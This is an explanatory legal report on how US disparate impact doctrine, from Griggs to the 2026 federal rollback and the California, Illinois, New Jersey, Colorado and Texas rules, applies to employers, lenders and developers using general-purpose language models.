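# What Disparate Impact Law Implies for General-Purpose Language Models

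## What does disparate impact law test, and what does it assume about a decision?

Disparate impact is a doctrine of United States civil rights law. It makes an employer, landlord or lender liable for a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the practice has an adequate justification. (A protected group is people who share a trait such as race, sex, religion, national origin, age or disability; the list varies by statute.) The plaintiff does not have to prove a discriminatory motive, as they would in a case of disparate treatment, which is intentionally treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Instead, the plaintiff starts by showing the disproportionate harm, and the two sides then argue over whether the defendant had a good enough reason for the practice.

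Courts and agencies developed disparate impact doctrine around aptitude tests, diploma requirements and similar devices used to decide who gets something and who doesn't. A general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, produces text for many tasks and has no single decision built into it. Whether the doctrine can apply to such a model depends on what its legal tests measure, which is easiest to see in the case that began the doctrine.

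### Griggs and the question of intent

The Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971) concerned a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four operating departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on employment discrimination, took effect on 2 July 1965. That day the company began to require new employees in every department except Labor to have satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests as well as a high school diploma. It soon let existing employees without a diploma transfer to the better-paid departments if they passed the Wonderlic, a general intelligence test, and a test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high school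 graduates, so roughly half of all graduates would have failed.

The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind these requirements, and the Supreme Court accepted that finding. The company even paid two thirds of the tuition for undereducated employees who took high school training. A disparate treatment claim would have failed because it requires discriminatory intent.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Court, looked instead at who the requirements excluded. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a battery that included the same two tests. Neither pair of figures came from Duke Power's own applicants, and the Court later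 became stricter about such evidence.

The company's justification for the requirements was weak. A vice president testified that they would generally improve the workforce, but nobody at the company had seriously studied whether they predicted performance. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the rule had continued to do the work well and win promotions. The Court held the requirements unlawful, and Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

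That phrase matters here because the Wonderlic was a general-purpose test, not designed for coal handling or any other job in the plant. The Court could still judge it because Duke Power had required it for particular jobs and set a pass mark, and the company had to show that the test was related to those jobs. Under 1966 EEOC guidance, which the Court followed, an employer could not justify using a test solely because an expert had prepared it.

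### The three steps

The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine eighteen years later in *Wards Cove Packing Co., Inc. v. Atonio* (1989). Two companies ran salmon canneries in Alaska, where Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the canning line and white workers held most of the better-paid jobs elsewhere. The plaintiffs relied on the difference between the two workforces as evidence of disparate impact. A majority rejected the comparison because the number of nonwhite people on a canning line did not show how many nonwhite electricians, accountants or boat captains were available to hire. The proper pool was the qualified population in the relevant labour market or, if those figures were unavailable, something equally informative, such as qualified applicants. The majority also required plaintiffs to trace the disparity to a specific practice, and it left them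 with the burden of persuasion throughout. The employer had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, which the plaintiff then had to defeat.

Congress responded to *Wards Cove* with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. One of the Act's stated purposes, according to the extract in Open Casebook, was to write into law the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" as they stood before that decision. The Act added section 703(k), reproduced in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which sets out a three-step test.

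1. The plaintiff must demonstrate that the employer uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact. Plaintiffs have to do this for each practice they challenge, with one exception: if the elements of a decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. "Demonstrates" means carrying the burden of persuasion as well as producing evidence, so on this point Congress undid *Wards Cove*. An employer who can show that the practice did not cause the disparity has no need to justify it.
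3. The plaintiff can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another available practice that meets the same need with less disparate impact, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

This text leaves room for very different readings. Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity". For alternatives, it referred courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision, and it gave no figure for how much smaller the disparity must be. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, which would make the second step easy to pass.

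*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) places the disputed statistical model on a graph, with the gap in outcomes between groups on the horizontal axis and the model's error at its task on the vertical axis. The plaintiff's opening evidence establishes the gap, and the employer's defence establishes the error. A less discriminatory alternative is then any model the employer could reasonably get that has a smaller gap and no more error. Cen and colleagues admit that the graph leaves out nuances, but it shows how much the legal test depends on numbers. Both sides need agreed ways to measure harm and performance. The graph also shows the plaintiff's practical difficulty, because proving that a better model exists may seem to require training one.

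### The four-fifths rule

In employment, the usual starting point for deciding whether a gap is large enough to warrant attention is a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel described the Guidelines as still in effect but called them unconstitutional. The next section discusses their future.

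The arithmetic is simple. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer's test passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. Each group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable outcome, here 60% and 40%. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the rate of the group that does best:

0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, counts as a warning sign. The employer in the example would have needed to pass 48 women to reach that threshold.

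The rule is a screening guideline for enforcement agencies and does not define liability. Under the Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 2024), agencies will "generally" take a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for a disparate impact in selection. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged applicants from one group. A larger gap may not count if it rests on a handful of people. For example, three passes out of five in one group against two out of five in another also gives 0.67, but one more pass in the second group would erase the difference.

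Even after a solid finding of adverse impact, the employer with the 0.67 ratio can defend its test with a validity study. The Guidelines accept three kinds. A criterion-related study shows that scores predict or correlate with important elements of job performance. A content study shows that the test is a fair sample of the work. A construct study shows that the test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well. Suppose a criterion-related study shows that the employer's test predicts performance, but the plaintiff finds another test that predicts it just as well and passes 55 men and 50 women, a ratio of 0.91. If the employer refuses to switch, the plaintiff has a strong case. If no such test exists, the employer should win despite the 0.67 ratio.

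Two further features of the Guidelines will matter for language models. They tie validity to a manner of use: evidence good enough to support a test as a pass/fail screen may be too weak to support ranking people by their scores on the same test. And they usually look at the whole selection process first. If the process as a whole has no adverse impact, the agencies will ordinarily leave its components alone. (The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group only. Age and disability discrimination come under other statutes.)

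### Housing and credit

Housing law is much the same, with some differences of emphasis. A Dallas nonprofit sued the Texas agency that distributes federal tax credits for low-income housing, arguing that the agency's choices kept such housing in Black neighbourhoods. The agency had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas where fewer than a tenth of residents were white, and for 37.4% in areas where at least nine tenths were. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act of 1968 allows disparate impact claims. The Act makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a dwelling, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling, because of race, and Justice Anthony Kennedy read the quoted phrase as referring to consequences.

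The housing department's regulation at the time had three stages close to those of Title VII. Unlike Title VII, it let a plaintiff challenge a practice that "predictably will cause" a discriminatory effect, as well as one that had already caused such an effect. This difference is relevant to anyone who tests software before release.

Kennedy limited the holding in ways that may matter more for AI than the holding itself. A plaintiff who shows a statistical disparity must also identify a policy that causes it. Kennedy called this a "robust causality requirement", and it keeps defendants from being held liable for disparities they did not create. A developer's choice to put one building in one place rather than another "may not be a policy at all". If another law leaves the defendant little discretion, the claim may fail for lack of causation. Kennedy also cautioned that the Title VII framework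 might not transfer exactly to housing.

Lower courts have enforced the limits. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, read them as stricter than the department's regulation. According to Justia's summary of *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), the court upheld the dismissal of a suit against apartment owners near Dallas who declined tenants' federal housing vouchers. A "no vouchers" rule is plainly a policy, but the plaintiff lost because its allegations did not show that the policy caused the disparity.

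Two statutes cover discrimination in lending. The 2015 ruling also covered section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which applies to lending (Orrick, *Supreme Court Upholds Disparate Impact Under Fair Housing Act*, 2015), so it settled the question for mortgages. Credit cards, car loans and business loans come under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that Act supports disparate impact claims. Lenders have had to look to regulators for the answer, which makes credit the least settled of the three areas.

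### From a hiring test to a language model

These laws differ, but a court needs the same five things to apply any of them: an identifiable practice, a pool of people subject to it, a favourable outcome that some of them receive, a purpose to judge the practice against, and somebody responsible for it. In *Griggs*, the practice was a diploma and test requirement, the pool was the workers and applicants it screened, the outcome was a job outside the company's Labor Department, the purpose was running a power station, and the responsible party was Duke Power.

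An ordinary machine-learning screening tool, which engineers call a classifier, has them too. A company trains it on records of past applicants, each with a label such as "hired" or "performed well". The tool then scores new applicants, and the employer interviews everyone above a cut-off. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) observes that the output of such models often translates directly into a decision about who gets the job or the loan, which is why traditional discrimination law can deal with them.

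Developers build a general-purpose language model differently. They begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large amount of text. It learns grammar and facts from the text, and also associations between names, neighbourhoods, accents and occupations. In post-training, the developer pushes the model towards useful and acceptable answers, for example by rewarding those that human raters prefer. The developer also adds guardrails, which are filters and standing instructions about what to refuse. Then the deployer, meaning the employer or lender that uses the system, adapts it again. The deployer may write its own instructions, connect the model to its files, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on the deployer's own examples. The developer does not need to have any particular decision about a person in mind at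 any stage before deployment.

Zollo and colleagues argue that if an employer has a language model read résumés and decide who gets an interview, disparate impact law still applies just as it would to a classifier. That seems right, because the employer has supplied all five elements, much as Duke Power did when it adopted an off-the-shelf general intelligence test. The law is harder to apply when the model's use is less clearly defined, or when the question is about the model itself, before anyone has put it to a particular use.

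A plaintiff has to name the practice that caused the disparity, and with a language model the candidates include the trained model, the deployer's instructions, the filters, and the setting that controls how random the answers are. Changing any of these may change the disparity. Title VII's exception for processes whose parts can't be separated for analysis might help a plaintiff, although Congress wrote it decades before anyone had this kind of system in mind. An instruction that runs on every application looks like a policy, but a single answer in one chat looks rather like the one-time decision Kennedy described.

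The comparison pool is no easier to identify. An employer knows who applied, but a developer has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom never mention their race. Many of the people affected by the model's answers are not users, such as a tenant a landlord asks about or a job candidate a recruiter asks about. *Wards Cove* calls for a comparison among people qualified for the position at issue, and a model on its own is not tied to any position.

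It is also not obvious what counts as the favourable outcome when the output is a reference letter, which can be warm or lukewarm, or advice on what salary to ask for, which can be bold or timid. Zollo and colleagues stress that such output often doesn't correspond clearly to a decision, and that a long conversation is hard to recreate in a test. Vagueness alone would not defeat a claim, since the Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that plaintiffs could use disparate impact to challenge subjective hiring judgements, but those judgements still end in a decision about who gets the job.

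Title VII requires a practice to be job related "for the position in question". The developer of a general-purpose model cannot identify that position, but a deployer can. Since the Guidelines tie validity to the manner of use, a developer probably cannot validate a model once for all its customers, just as the publisher of the Wonderlic test could not have validated it once for every employer in the country.

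Title VII claims can be brought against employers, employment agencies, labour organisations and those who run training programmes, along with some federal bodies. The statute does not name companies that only train a model, though "employer" includes an employer's agent, and "employment agency" covers anyone who regularly procures workers for employers. Zollo and colleagues note that American civil rights law has traditionally held the deployer responsible as the decision-maker, and that recent cases suggest developers may also be held responsible.

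Suppose a recruiter gives a chat assistant 200 résumés, asks for a paragraph on each, reads the paragraphs and invites 30 people to interview. The invitations go disproportionately to white applicants. Were the assistant's paragraphs part of the decision, or did the recruiter alone decide? Could a plaintiff calculate an impact ratio for the paragraphs? What business need would the developer have to defend if it knew nothing about the job? Could the developer have trained a version with a smaller gap, and would taking race into account in that training itself be disparate treatment? These questions matter only if the rules in this section still bind someone, which needs to be checked first because of the events of 2026.

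## Which disparate impact rules still apply in the United States at the end of 2026?

Most disparate impact rules still apply, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing them. An employer whose screening software disproportionately rejects Black applicants can still lose a Title VII case in federal court, though the rejected applicants will almost certainly have to bring the case themselves.

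Statutes, precedent, agency rules and guidance, and enforcement are easy to confuse, but each changes in a different way. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Precedent is the courts' reading of a statute, and lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's reading until that Court revises it. Agencies issue rules and guidance to explain how they read a statute, and they can withdraw these, sometimes only after taking public comments. Enforcement is an agency's choice of which cases to investigate and bring, and new leadership can change those choices immediately.

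Title VI of the 1964 Act bars discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, such as a school or a hospital. Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI. Agencies added it by regulation, and the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs could not sue to enforce those regulations. Because the rule was only in regulations, the Justice Department could remove it for its own grant recipients without Congress, and did so on 10 December 2025 by rescinding the relevant parts of its Title VI regulations. Title VII's disparate impact rule is harder to undo because Congress put the three-step test into the statute in 1991.

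### The federal retreat

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, on 23 April 2025. The order could not amend any statute and mainly addressed enforcement. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, it directed all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of statutes and regulations to the extent they include disparate impact liability. The Justice Department and the chair of the EEOC had to find and stop any pending enforcement that relied on the theory. The order also directed the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that use a disparate impact standard.

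Financial regulators were among the first to pull back from disparate impact. By the end of August 2025, the National Credit Union Administration had removed it from its fair lending guide, and its examiners would no longer check for it (Reg Report, *‘Disparate impact’ being written out of NCUA exam, supervision processes*, 2025). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went further in its 2026 credit rule, which the section on fair lending covers.

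The EEOC then began to withdraw its own guidance and data collection. On 21 July 2026, its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger private employers count their workers by job category, race and sex. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*, note that the agency had used these reports to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations. The reports cover employees but not applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from them. On 28 October, the EEOC also rescinded its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect.

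On 7 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, announced that it would stop bringing disparate impact claims "in any context". It had brought them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, but it now says that neither statute ever authorised them. It will still pursue intentional discrimination in credit. It also modified three settlements with car dealers so that it will no longer monitor or enforce them, although the dealers cannot challenge penalties they have already paid, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

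The Section 5 decision may matter more to AI developers than to car dealers. Section 5 covers a much wider range of businesses than Title VII, which applies to employers and a short list of other organisations. The FTC's old theory of "unfair discrimination" might therefore have let a federal agency bring a case against a company that trains a model but never hires or lends to the people it affects. It is uncertain whether courts would have accepted such a case, and the FTC no longer intends to bring one.

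### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on 9 June that they were not.

The Office starts from the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which the Supreme Court reads as promising equal treatment, not equal results. A neutral law does not violate that guarantee just because it affects one race more than another. The Office then argues that disparate impact liability pushes employers to discriminate. Nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group more than others. If an employer can be sued over any such gap, it has a reason to track outcomes by race and change its decisions until the gaps are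 small enough to avoid a suit. Changing decisions because of race is disparate treatment. Since the government may not order employers to discriminate, the Office concludes that it may not pressure them to do so either.

The Supreme Court has come close to this argument without adopting it. In *Inclusive Communities*, Justice Kennedy warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions", but he allowed the claims, within limits. The Office's idea that disparate impact is a tool to "smoke out" hidden intent comes from Justice Antonin Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about firefighters' promotions.

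The newest support comes from voting law. Congress amended section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 to prohibit certain discriminatory results, and courts read it broadly for decades. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a dispute over congressional districts, the Supreme Court held that section 2 imposes liability only when the circumstances give rise to "a strong inference" of intentional discrimination. Plaintiffs who want a different map must also show that it would serve the state's legitimate aims just as well. The Office wants courts to update Title VII in the same way. It adapts a line about a "colorblind Constitution" from *Allen v. Milligan*, a voting case the Court had decided a week earlier, by inserting "disparate-impact" and "Title VII" in square brackets.

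The comparison is partly sound, because in both areas Congress wrote a law about results and worries about racial quotas followed. But Congress also wrote the employer's defence and the plaintiff's reply into Title VII, so courts have less to work out for themselves. The remedies also differ, because a state that draws a majority-Black district sorts voters by race, while an employer that drops an irrelevant diploma requirement does not sort anyone. The Office answers that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. It cites, among other things, Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case, but that dissent has no force as precedent.

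The Office does not call the statute itself unconstitutional. When one plausible reading of a law would raise serious constitutional problems, lawyers try to adopt another plausible reading that avoids them. The Office therefore reads Title VII as a way of detecting probable intent, and it sets three limits on liability.

Its limit on business necessity would have the largest effect. An employer would have to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would be presumptively job related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job could fail. The employer in the previous section, whose test had an impact ratio of 0.67, would need only a plausible reason for using the test, not a validity study.

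A plaintiff would have to name the specific practice and show that it, rather than an outside factor or another of the employer's practices, caused the disparity. The complaint would have to contain facts that make this plausible. This would be hard for someone rejected by a language model, who usually has to file before seeing the employer's instructions to the model or records of other applicants.

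A plaintiff would also have to prove that an alternative causes less disparate impact and is equally effective, taking its cost and other burdens into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer would win. In the earlier example, the employer could reject the plaintiff's alternative test because it cost more.

Of these limits, the causation rule is fairly well supported, since Title VII requires a practice that "causes" a disparate impact and Justice Kennedy required robust causality in housing cases. The rule on alternatives is more open to dispute because its language about cost comes from a plurality opinion in *Watson*. *Wards Cove* adopted that language, but in 1991 Congress told courts to use the law as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*.

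The low bar for business necessity is much harder to defend. The Office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high school graduation, both of which the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Duke Power vice president's vague testimony in that case would probably have satisfied the Office. The Court also ruled against Duke Power without finding a discriminatory purpose. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of one, given the company's segregated jobs and when it imposed the tests. That may well be true, but the Court did not base its decision on it.

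The opinion does not cover disparate impact claims about age, because courts review age classifications less strictly than racial ones under the Constitution. It also allows the government to use statistics as evidence in intentional discrimination cases.

### The reply, and the case for keeping the doctrine for AI

On 1 July a group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that since 1964 the text of Title VII has covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of employment opportunities, whatever the employer's motive. They say that the Supreme Court has enforced the bans on both disparate treatment and disparate impact for decades, and that the Office offered no evidence that the established reading pushes employers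 into racial decisions. They add that *Callais* concerned deliberate, race-based redistricting and so has little to do with hiring tests.

The demand for evidence is reasonable, because the Office's constitutional argument depends on a claim about how employers behave. The claim is plausible, though. In the events behind *Ricci*, New Haven threw out its firefighters' exam results partly, it said, because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Office would need to show that employers often respond this way, and that they don't more often find a better test.

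The former officials are particularly concerned about AI because, they argue, disparate impact is one of the few legal protections that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers. They argue that the Office's reading would let employers adopt such tools without validating them. Writing for herself two months later in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) points out that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. She argues that until Congress passes laws written for AI, protection against such rejections must depend mainly on the old question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

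This argument is strong even if AI tools are no more biased than human recruiters. A test of intent requires a person with a discriminatory motive, and there may be no such person when an employer buys a résumé screener to save time. The employer can nearly always give an innocent explanation. That explanation would usually end the case under the Office's reading, but under *Griggs* the employer would still have to show that the screener's judgements relate to the job.

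The Office's worry about racial balancing also applies to AI, perhaps more than it did to paper tests. A developer can retrain a model toward almost any ratio it chooses, whereas rewriting an aptitude test to reach a particular ratio is slow and expensive. A later section discusses whether such retraining would be lawful.

The executive branch treats the Office's opinions as authoritative, but courts do not have to follow them. The Justice Department announced that businesses could use tests and background checks "without fear of violating Title VII" simply because outcomes differ between groups, but it cannot promise that, because it does not control private plaintiffs or judges. The Office relies on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told courts to find the best reading of a statute for themselves instead of deferring to an agency. Under that decision,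 courts do not owe deference to the Office's reading either.

### Where the Uniform Guidelines stand

The EEOC's version of the Uniform Guidelines was still in effect in late October 2026, but the agency was close to withdrawing it. The agency's summer regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Rules often take effect later than such agendas project.

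The EEOC and the Justice Department each sent a rescission to the White House on 16 October. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, the government's public list of rules under review, still listed both as pending on 22 October, so neither agency had issued a final rule by then. If the EEOC keeps to its timetable, its Guidelines will remain in effect until the new year. It could also move faster, as it did in October when it made its vote on arrest records effective immediately. Anyone relying on the four-fifths rule can check the Federal Register for the EEOC's entry, number 3046-AB43.

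That entry covers only the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, including the standards for validating a test. Repealing the duty to keep records of selection procedures and their effects by race, sex and ethnicity will take longer, because the EEOC must first propose the repeal and take comments. On 24 June, the White House renewed its approval of the recordkeeping requirements through June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

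The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal jobs, removed the Guidelines from its federal hiring regulations on 31 July, in an interim rule that it may still revise after public comment. OPM kept the requirements that hiring practices be job related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job. The law firm NT Lakis pointed out that the change had little immediate effect on private employers because the EEOC's version remained valid.

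Rescinding the Guidelines may not give employers the relief they expect. As National Law Review explains, a plaintiff can still bring a disparate impact claim and the employer must still prove business necessity, because both are in the statute. Rescission removes the agreed method of proving it, and courts may or may not keep using the Guidelines' principles as persuasive authority. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that the Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone, which an employer could understandably find oppressive. But an employer that discards its validation studies in 2027 could later face a judge who wants to see them.

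The uncertainty is greater for AI tools than for ordinary tests. Employers have decades of practice validating typing and mechanical aptitude tests, but very little validating language models. Without the Guidelines, the first courts to hear cases about AI tools will have less to rely on.

### Private suits and state law

Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII. They must first file a charge with the EEOC but do not need the agency's support. If it declines to act, they can ask for a notice allowing them to go to court, ordinarily after 180 days. They can also sue under the Fair Housing Act, where *Inclusive Communities* remains the law. Credit applicants can sue too, though the legal basis for their claims is less certain.

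Private suits will not fully replace agency enforcement. The 1991 Act allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so a winning disparate impact plaintiff generally receives back pay, a court order and lawyers' fees. A single rejected applicant has little money at stake and cannot see the employer's data. The EEOC could investigate a pattern across thousands of applicants before anyone filed suit. Class actions can partly replace such investigations, but they are expensive.

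State law fills part of the gap, and three states have rules that plainly reach automated decisions.

The California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated-decision systems, issued under the state's employment discrimination law, took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover computational processes that make employment decisions or help people make them. An assistant that summarises résumés for a recruiter could therefore be covered even if the recruiter makes the final decision. The rules make anti-bias testing relevant evidence, so an employer can cite its tests in its defence and a plaintiff can cite their absence. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. A software vendor may count as the employer's agent if it performs functions such as screening applicants on the employer's behalf.

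An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that "has the effect" of subjecting employees to discrimination in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and other employment matters. Its definition of AI expressly includes generative AI, so it covers language models. Employers must give notice when they use AI in these employment matters, and they may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The amendment does not itself state a business necessity defence. Employers will presumably argue that the usual one applies, but a court could disagree.

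New Jersey's disparate impact rules cover the widest range of subjects. The state's Division on Civil Rights adopted them in December 2025, and they apply to employment, housing, credit and public accommodations and directly address automated tools. The Division had already explained in its January 2025 guidance that an organisation can be liable for a discriminatory tool that another company built, even if no one meant to discriminate.

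(Colorado and Texas have passed AI statutes of their own, which the next section examines.)

The federal retreat does not repeal any of these state rules. Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. But courts could still invalidate the state rules. Executive Order 14281 directed the attorney general to look for grounds on which federal law might override them, and the Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional argument would threaten them if the Supreme Court accepted it, because the guarantee of equal protection also binds the states. For now, a company that hires in several states has to plan for the strictest state's rules.

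The position in late 2026 is as follows.

| Source of law | Who can enforce it | Is intent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | Private plaintiffs; the EEOC and Justice Department have authority but have largely abandoned impact cases | No, under the statute and *Griggs*; the Office of Legal Counsel would require a strong inference of it |
| Fair Housing Act | Private plaintiffs; the housing and justice departments | No, but the plaintiff must prove causation |
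| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Private plaintiffs; federal regulators | Unsettled in the Supreme Court; the FTC says yes |
| Title VI (recipients of federal money) | Funding agencies; private plaintiffs for intentional discrimination only | Yes, under the Justice Department's rules since December 2025 |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | FTC only | The FTC no longer treats it as a discrimination law |
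| California employment rules | State Civil Rights Department; private plaintiffs | No |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | State Department of Human Rights; private plaintiffs | No |
| New Jersey Law Against Discrimination | State Division on Civil Rights; private plaintiffs | No |

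## What do the Colorado and Texas statutes ask of a general-purpose model's developer?

A developer that forbids customers from using its model for decisions about people's jobs, loans or homes has very few duties under either state's law. Colorado's statute takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Texas's has been in force since 1 January 2026. Neither requires anyone to train a language model for equal outcomes or to test it for unequal ones. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that came closer to requiring such tests, but repealed it before it took effect.

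A hypothetical case makes the three laws easier to compare. A finance company makes personal loans online in both states. It builds a loan screener on a general-purpose chatbot, using an ordinary business account. The company instructs the model to read each application, the applicant's bank statements and a short covering letter, then write a summary ending in "approve", "refer" or "decline". A loan officer reads the summary and nearly always follows it. After a year, the company has approved 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. The chatbot's developer has never marketed it to lenders and does not know about the screener. The developer's terms of use prohibit customers from basing credit decisions on the chatbot's output.

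### Colorado's 2024 act

The central term in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was "algorithmic discrimination", which covered any use of an AI system that resulted in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. "Treatment" corresponds to disparate treatment and "impact" to disparate impact, so a use could be algorithmic discrimination even if nobody intended the result.

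The word "unlawful" probably applies to both. If so, a disparity would have counted only where some other law already prohibited it, and the act's disparate impact standard would have come from employment, housing and credit law. For the finance company, whether a disparity counted would have depended on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, which is unsettled, or on Colorado's own credit laws.

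Developers of "high-risk" systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination that they knew about or could reasonably foresee. A developer that met the act's documentation requirements would have been presumed to have taken such care. The documents would have had to cover the training data, the system's limitations, how the developer had checked its data sources for bias, and how it had evaluated the system for performance and discrimination before release. If the developer later found that a deployed system had probably caused algorithmic discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

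The act did not explicitly require developers to test. But a developer could not describe an evaluation it had never carried out, and admitting that there was none would have weakened its defence that it had used reasonable care. The act also gave a defence to developers that found and fixed a violation through red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the system misbehave), if they also followed a recognised risk management framework. A developer's self-testing for bias did not in itself count as algorithmic discrimination.

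As introduced, Colorado's SB 205 would have placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. They would have had to keep a detailed summary of the training content and explain the model's design choices, training methods and limitations to businesses building on it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) still named general-purpose models in its definition of a developer. By the time both houses had finished amending the bill, they had removed the separate duties.

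The act could still cover the models, because a system's status depended on how people used it. Any AI system was high-risk if, once deployed, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision is, roughly, one that affects someone's access to work, credit, housing, education and similar goods, or the terms on which they get them. Chatbots were excluded if their use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, but they lost this exclusion if they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

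The loan screener would therefore have been high-risk. The finance company would have owed most of the duties, including a risk management programme, a yearly impact assessment, and reasons and an appeal for rejected applicants. The chatbot developer's duty of care extended only to "intended and contracted uses", which did not include lending. Its documentation duties were worded more broadly, covering reasonably foreseeable uses and the steps it had taken against discrimination in the system's "reasonably foreseeable deployment". Anyone who sells a capable chatbot can foresee that somebody will use it to read loan applications. So the developer might have had to document its work on bias in lending without owing any duty of care about the results. It could have argued that the finance company had built a new system and was that system's only developer, but the text is unclear on this point.

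No court will settle it either. The act's original start date was 1 February 2026, and a 2025 bill delayed it to 30 June 2026, according to Braidwood (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, as the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) records. (The replacement's own effective date is 1 January 2027, which leaves an odd gap on paper in the second half of 2026. But Braidwood reports that the 2024 obligations never went live, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the old act "never implemented".)

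### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) omits the duty of care, the impact assessments and the term "algorithmic discrimination". It instead requires developers to give documents to deployers, and deployers to give notices and rights to the people they make decisions about. The act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

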